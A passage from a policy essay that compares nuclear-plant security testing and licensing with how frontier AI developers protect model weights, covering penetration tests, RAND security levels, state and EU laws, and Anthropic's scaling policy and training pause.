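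The staff also wanted to stop calling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". Losing a complete target set would no longer count as a violation in itself. The staff planned to use a scoring method developed by the industry to limit how many features of the design basis threat a scenario could combine. Inspectors would stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. The paper acknowledged that people might conclude that the exercises no longer tested the full threat.

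The commissioners' April decision, NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), accepted the new role for plants and the end of the labels. It kept one NRC-run exercise per inspection instead of two, along with NRC inspection of a plant-run exercise. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will only observe one plant-run exercise.

Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) quotes Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's reactor office, defending these changes. Groom expected both sides to learn more if they stopped thinking about who had won, and thought the plants' knowledge of their own buildings would make the scenarios more realistic. The first argument has some merit, because an owner who fears a bad mark has reason to dispute the scenario and rehearse for the test. But without the labels, the annual report to Congress will no longer show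 how often the attackers win.

Lyman calls the move to plant-run exercises "legally dubious" and notes that the NRC's staff had not offered it as an option. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the commission "shall conduct security evaluations" and must deal with conflicts of interest that could influence the exercises. According to the NRC's background paper, plant-run exercises lack all three of the safeguards it lists against such conflicts: independent attackers, standardized laser equipment and scenarios written by the agency.

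The industry made a similar proposal after the poor test results of the 1990s. Captain David Orrik, who led the NRC's tests at the time, dismissed it as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". The NRC's staff have until June 2028 to produce a plan for the change, and could still include new safeguards. Without such safeguards, Orrik's criticism would largely apply to the new system.

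### Testing a company and testing its model

The nearest equivalent of these exercises for a computer network is a penetration test. The owner authorizes specialists to break in, agrees with them which systems they may touch, and receives a list of the weaknesses they find. Red teaming is broader. The team imitates a particular kind of attacker with a particular goal, such as reaching the weights, and may test buildings and staff as well as software. Often only a few managers know in advance, so the exercise also tests whether the security staff notice and respond, whereas surprising a nuclear plant's armed guards in this way would be unsafe.

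AI companies also use "red teaming" for attempts to make a model misbehave. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes red teaming of the filters that block dangerous requests, and rewards for people who find ways past them. Other tests check the model itself for dangerous goals. These methods are useful, but they don't show whether an intruder could copy the weights, since even a model that refuses every dangerous request could be stored on a badly protected server.

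Companies disclose much less about tests of their own networks. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected audits of its ASL-3 security to include regular independent testing by expert red-teamers. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that the security firm SpecterOps was carrying out simulated attacks on its office, cloud and production systems. OpenAI did not state in the announcement how long the testers had, what was off limits or how close they came to the weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test resembled an OC2 operation or an OC4 one.

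A developer could publish more about its tests without helping an attacker. It could state the class of attacker the testers imitated, the size of the team, how many weeks the test lasted, what it excluded, how many layers the team got through and how soon the defenders noticed. The NRC has long published numbers for the whole industry without giving details about weaknesses at particular plants.

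### Tests by government teams

The 2025 RAND study by Mitch and colleagues sets out four ways to improve security at AI developers, two of which involve government testers. Under the strictest, a new institute in the US Commerce Department would enforce security standards for high-risk models through independent government penetration tests, audits, inspections and whistleblower reports. The least strict would impose no standards but would offer more developers access to government testers.

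The other two approaches are a security authorization for companies that sell AI to the federal government and an industry-run certification. Both would rely on regular vulnerability scans and audits by outside assessors. Scans, which search automatically for known flaws, are cheap and worth doing often, but they reveal little about what a patient intruder could achieve. Mitch and colleagues expect the strictest approach to provide the most security and to burden companies the most.

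Government testers do not depend on the developer for their next contract, so they would avoid the kind of conflict of interest that Wackenhut had. They may also know how foreign intelligence services work. But they might not use their best methods, because the company would then learn about them. Some developers may also be reluctant to show their weak points to a government that could one day want the weights itself. Keeping the testers separate from the agencies that break into foreign networks would reduce this concern, but the testers would lose access to some of those agencies' knowledge.

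The nuclear record suggests some rules for such tests, whoever carries them out. The developer should not choose the attackers or write the scenario, and the staff who monitor the network should not know the date. The test report should list any defences the developer added for the occasion.

### What a pass shows

A single exercise is a small sample. A guard force that would lose one attack in five would still have an 80 percent chance of winning one exercise and a 64 percent chance of winning two in a row. To show with 95 percent confidence that it would lose fewer than one attack in ten, a force would have to win 29 exercises in a row, which would take more than 80 years at one exercise every three years. The NRC learns more than this calculation implies, because its scenarios target weak points and it can compare dozens of similar plants. Comparing frontier AI developers would be less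 informative because there are only a few of them.

A win for the guards is still meaningful because the mock attack has known limits. It supports the claim that these guards, when prepared, can stop roughly this many people with these weapons. The claim will probably hold next year too, since walls and rifles change slowly.

A pass on a network test is harder to interpret. The network may resist every attack the testers know and still fall to a flaw that nobody has reported. It also changes whenever staff update software or connect a new supplier, so the result may be out of date within weeks. At nuclear power plants, cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings from NRC security inspections in 2025, while force-on-force inspections accounted for only five. The NRC expects fewer cybersecurity findings as the plants' programmes mature, and is reducing cybersecurity inspections from every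 two years to every three.

Testers can partly account for unknown flaws by starting inside the network. The developer gives them the access that such a flaw or a dishonest employee would provide, and they test whether the next layer of security stops them. RAND's SL3 benchmark already assumes that attackers have this access.

Failing a test is much stronger evidence than passing one. If ten professionals reach the weights in eight weeks, the system is below SL3, because an OC3 attacker could do the same. If they do not, a larger or more patient team might still have succeeded. This comparison shows the very large difference in effort. The figures for the test and the three years for OC5 are assumptions, and the rest come from RAND's attacker classes.

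| Operation | People | Time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | 10 | 8 weeks | 80 |
| OC4 | 100 | 1 year | 5,200 |
| OC5 | 1,000 | 3 years | 156,000 |

### Evidence for SL4 or SL5

A government could stage a test on the scale of OC4. The budget RAND assumes for such an operation, up to $10 million, is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but a hundred skilled people would be hard to spare for a year. SL4 only requires a system to stop most OC4 operations. If five full-scale tests all failed to reach the weights, the government could be about 97 percent confident that more than half of such operations would fail.

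That would satisfy the definition but would not make the weights safe, because the leading states can try more than 100 times a year. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one theft. Showing with 95 percent confidence that each attempt's chance of success was below 1 percent would take 299 mock attacks, all of them unsuccessful, which is far more than would be practical.

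No test team can reproduce an OC5 operation, because it does not have years to spend or decades of earlier access to draw on. The law also limits what the team can do, since a developer can consent to attacks on its own systems but not on its suppliers or its employees' private lives. A claim to SL5 would therefore need an argument that combines several kinds of evidence.

Independent engineers with full access would review the whole design, including the hardware, looking especially for anything that could defeat several layers at once. Test teams would then attack each layer separately, starting just outside it. If 20 independent attempts on a layer all failed, testers could be 95 percent confident that similar attempts would succeed less than 14 percent of the time. Eight layers of that quality would be very strong together if they failed independently, but testing them one at a time cannot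 show that they do.

Unannounced drills would test for everyday failings like those seen at Y-12. Authorized staff could try to send out a harmless file as large as a compressed copy of the weights and record how long it takes anyone to stop them. Several drills at different times, particularly at night or during a busy product launch, would reveal more than a single drill.

Intelligence agencies could provide the most direct evidence, because they might learn that a foreign state had obtained the weights or had tried and given up. Such reports would be incomplete and mostly secret, and their absence would prove little.

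RAND asks only that protection at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed", which leaves room for this kind of case. A developer making the claim should explain which parts rest on tests, which on design reviews and which on assumptions that nobody has been able to check. After a major change in hardware, suppliers or staff access, the claim should lapse until the reviewers have examined the new arrangement.

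## Legal duties and voluntary commitments

If a mock attack shows that a nuclear plant's guards are not good enough, the owner has to fix the problem or face penalties from the NRC. An AI developer whose network fails a penetration test can usually decide for itself how to respond. A security level restrains a company only if someone outside the company can check whether it meets that level and act if it does not.

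### From treaty to licence, and how a company can lose it

The amended convention requires each party to have laws that provide for licensing, inspection and sanctions. The United States already had such laws. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, private companies need a licence to hold plutonium or enriched uranium, and the NRC now issues these licences.

A company applying to hold Category I material submits a security plan showing how it will meet the NRC's rules, including the design basis threat. Once the NRC approves the plan, the company has to follow it as a condition of the licence. The company may strengthen the plan on its own, but needs the NRC's approval for any change that would make it less effective.

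Inspectors then compare the site with the plan. If they find a violation, the NRC can demand a correction, impose a fine of more than $300,000 per violation per day, or order the company to change or stop its operations. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for wilful violations. As a last resort, the NRC can revoke the licence and take possession of the nuclear material.

The NRC rarely orders a plant to shut down, but the threat is credible. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to close after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. That order concerned safety, but the NRC can issue similar orders over security, and a long shutdown costs an owner far more than most fines.

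This system does not cover every site. Y-12, where three activists reached the uranium building in 2012, has no NRC licence that could be revoked, because the Department of Energy both owns the site and oversees its security.

### What binds AI developers at the end of 2026

No US or EU law requires a licence to train a frontier model or store its weights. Most explicit security levels are in AI companies' own frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI counted 11 other companies that had published one by March 2026. Each company chooses its own security level, judges whether it has reached that level and can rewrite its framework.

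The European Union comes closest to a binding duty. Its AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure behind them. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also take measures such as background checks on staff who could access the weights, or use alternatives that achieve the same objectives. A March 2025 draft called for at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, but the final code specifies no level.

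The code exempts a model from these security measures if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This exemption resembles a rule for moving models to a lower security level, but it has no waiting period.

The act lets the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn from the European market, although withdrawal would not make the weights harder to steal.

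California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering. It does not set a required security level or specify which attackers developers must defend against. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. A developer must report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. The law would therefore not require a developer to report a theft by a government that quietly used the model for research.

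New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. State AI laws may not last, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

Federal law punishes people who steal trade secrets or break into computers, but no federal statute sets a security level for weights. The worldwide chip rule that the US government stopped enforcing in May 2025 would also have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

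Six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that covers controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and that could later lead to federal legislation. Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

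| Source of the duty | Security level or attacker | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| US licence for Category I material | Category I and the design basis threat | NRC |
| Company frameworks | Anthropic and Google DeepMind name both | The company |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer names its attackers; no level | European Commission |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Neither | State attorney general |
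| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Neither | State attorney general |
| White House accord | Press summaries mention neither | The signatories |

The European and Californian rules can bind a developer to its written commitments, but they let the developer decide much of what to commit to. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps the documents it needs for legal compliance separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a regulator may not be able to enforce a promise made in the policy.

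### Anthropic's new policy of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security at roughly SL4 is in the second group. Anthropic previously started from strict requirements that it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker requirements and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

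GovAI reports two reasons for the change besides Anthropic's fear that less careful rivals would set the pace. Reaching a threshold under the old policy could trigger very costly protections or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also stressed how much work ASL-3 had taken and considered SL5 impossible at present.

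GovAI's researchers were at first rather negative about the change. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had understood the promise to pause as binding. The researchers also thought that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its security goals.

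They became more positive after studying the policy closely. Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had never clearly defined the standard above ASL-3.

GovAI's defence is persuasive about honesty but less so about security. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least accuse Anthropic of breaking its word if it built a very dangerous model without stronger protection. They could not accuse a company of that for ignoring a recommendation to the industry.

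Anthropic added some checks in return. It publishes a roadmap of security goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as firm commitments. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an outside party reviews about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. The reviewer does not judge the results, so Anthropic could pass with weak security if it published its reports on time. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least 200 employees receive the full risk reports. This internal check may be more useful than the outside review, because some of those employees will know whether the reports describe the company's security accurately.

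Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It also suggests that developers and states under a credible common regime would not need to guard their weights against one another. Nuclear practice offers little support for this, since countries that have joined the convention still guard their plutonium against one another.

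### The delayed training run

Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the company had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it then had. Alignment means making a model behave as people intend. The company therefore delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

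Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough were circulating at the time.

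Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can restrict access and install better monitoring in that time, but the specialized hardware and isolated storage in RAND's SL4 benchmark would take much longer. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to resume.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, also proposed principles for federal legislation. One would block companies from training or releasing models past certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). This would be close to a licence condition, although a regulator would still have to define what improvement each threshold required.

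In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. Lifland was mainly concerned with aligning very advanced AI. A domestic law could do more on its own to prevent theft than to reduce alignment risks, because an American company can protect its weights whether or not a Chinese company protects its own.

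### What RAND learned from other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States enforces security in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. They found that governments and industry bodies had set up these systems because they thought companies would not spend enough on security if left to the market. One reason nuclear and chemical companies would spend too little is that much of the harm from a disaster falls on people outside the company.

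Suppose better security costs an AI developer $500 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 2 percent. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, the improvement saves it an average of $160 million a year, so it has no financial reason to pay for it. If the theft would also do $20 billion of damage to others, the total saving is $1.76 billion a year, well above the cost of the security. A large enough penalty, or a licence condition, could make the developer take the damage to others into account.

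Mitch and colleagues concluded that enforcement needs a capable organization in charge, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance and penalties or rewards. Their cases show what happens when one of these is missing:

- Some electricity companies did not fully follow their industry's voluntary standards. In 2005 Congress gave the industry body the power to penalize them.
- The agency that enforces security for US health records lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 and at one point had only 60, while complaints rose substantially.
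- Some automated scanners used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.
- The legal authority for the US chemical security programme expired in 2023. The government can no longer enforce its standards, although the chemicals are just as dangerous.

The chemical programme is a warning for AI because enforcement stopped even though its requirements were already in place. Nuclear regulation has all the necessary parts, but Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to determine which system produced the best security. They also interviewed few current employees of AI companies, so their estimates of the burden on developers are uncertain.

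They rated four options for AI:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by a new federal institute | High | High | High |
| Authorization for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

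Only the first option would be mandatory for every developer of a high-risk model. The institute could fine developers, suspend their operations and publish their failures. The second depends on how much companies want federal contracts, and they might forgo the contracts if the rules were very strict. Industry certification would draw on developers' technical knowledge, but companies might not join if the rules were strict.

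Mitch and colleagues think the choice of option should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI could become and whether the market can deal with that danger. The voluntary options are weak against theft for misuse, because the least careful developer can decline to take part and a thief needs to steal from only one company.

### Help from the state

Regulators can order a company to stop a foreign intelligence service, but the company may not be able to do so without help. Three kinds of help would fill gaps that are hard to fill with money.

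An employer vetting an applicant can check references and criminal records but cannot search intelligence files for links to a foreign service. Government vetting would make it harder for a state to place someone inside the company, but it could also exclude good researchers. US security clearances generally require citizenship, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. A separate check for access to weights, without the citizenship rule, would exclude fewer of them.

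The government could also warn a company that a particular group was targeting it, or that a supplier was compromised. Some of these warnings would be classified, so the company would need staff with security clearances and a secure place to receive them. The programme for government contractors that handle classified information already provides for both.

Finally, the government could provide guarded sites. In July 2025 the Department of Energy selected four of its sites for private AI data centres, including Oak Ridge, where Y-12 stands. The department mainly wanted to speed up construction and supply more power, but such a site could also provide a guarded perimeter and armed response, which would help against a break-in but do little to stop someone using a stolen password.

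### Cost, competition and power

Strict rules would be easiest for the richest companies to bear. A security programme that costs $200 million a year would take 1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 40 percent at one that earns $500 million. Regulators can limit the burden on smaller companies by applying the rules only to dangerous models. They should not exempt a company just because it is small, since its model would be just as useful to a thief. Public money for vetting or secure buildings would be a better way to help.

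Mitch and colleagues also warn that security rules could slow American developers while Chinese competitors face no such rules, but theft helps those competitors too. If a theft would erase five months of a developer's lead and has a 20 percent chance of happening, preventing it saves one month of lead on average. Rules that prevent the theft and cause a delay of less than a month would therefore leave the developer better off, even before counting the danger of misuse. Among American developers, common rules also reduce the fear that a careful company will fall behind a careless one.

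The hardest objection is that a government that vets the staff, guards the building and can suspend the company's operations could use the same powers to decide who may use the model, or to take it for itself. This is less of a worry with plutonium, which has few commercial uses, than with a frontier model, which could help run much of an economy, spy on a population or plan a war. Leaving everything to the company also concentrates power, because strong protection against outsiders does not stop the company's own leaders from misusing the model. Anthropic recommends that, at its highest threshold, controls apply even to a developer's chief executive.

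Similar limits could apply to officials. The agencies that vet staff and guard the gate do not need access to the weights. Testers need some access, but a company employee could approve and record each use. A regulator that suspends a company's operations should have to give its reasons and defend them in court, as the NRC must when a company challenges the loss of its licence. These limits would make it harder for officials to take control of a model under the pretext of protecting it, but they would not stop a government willing to break the law.
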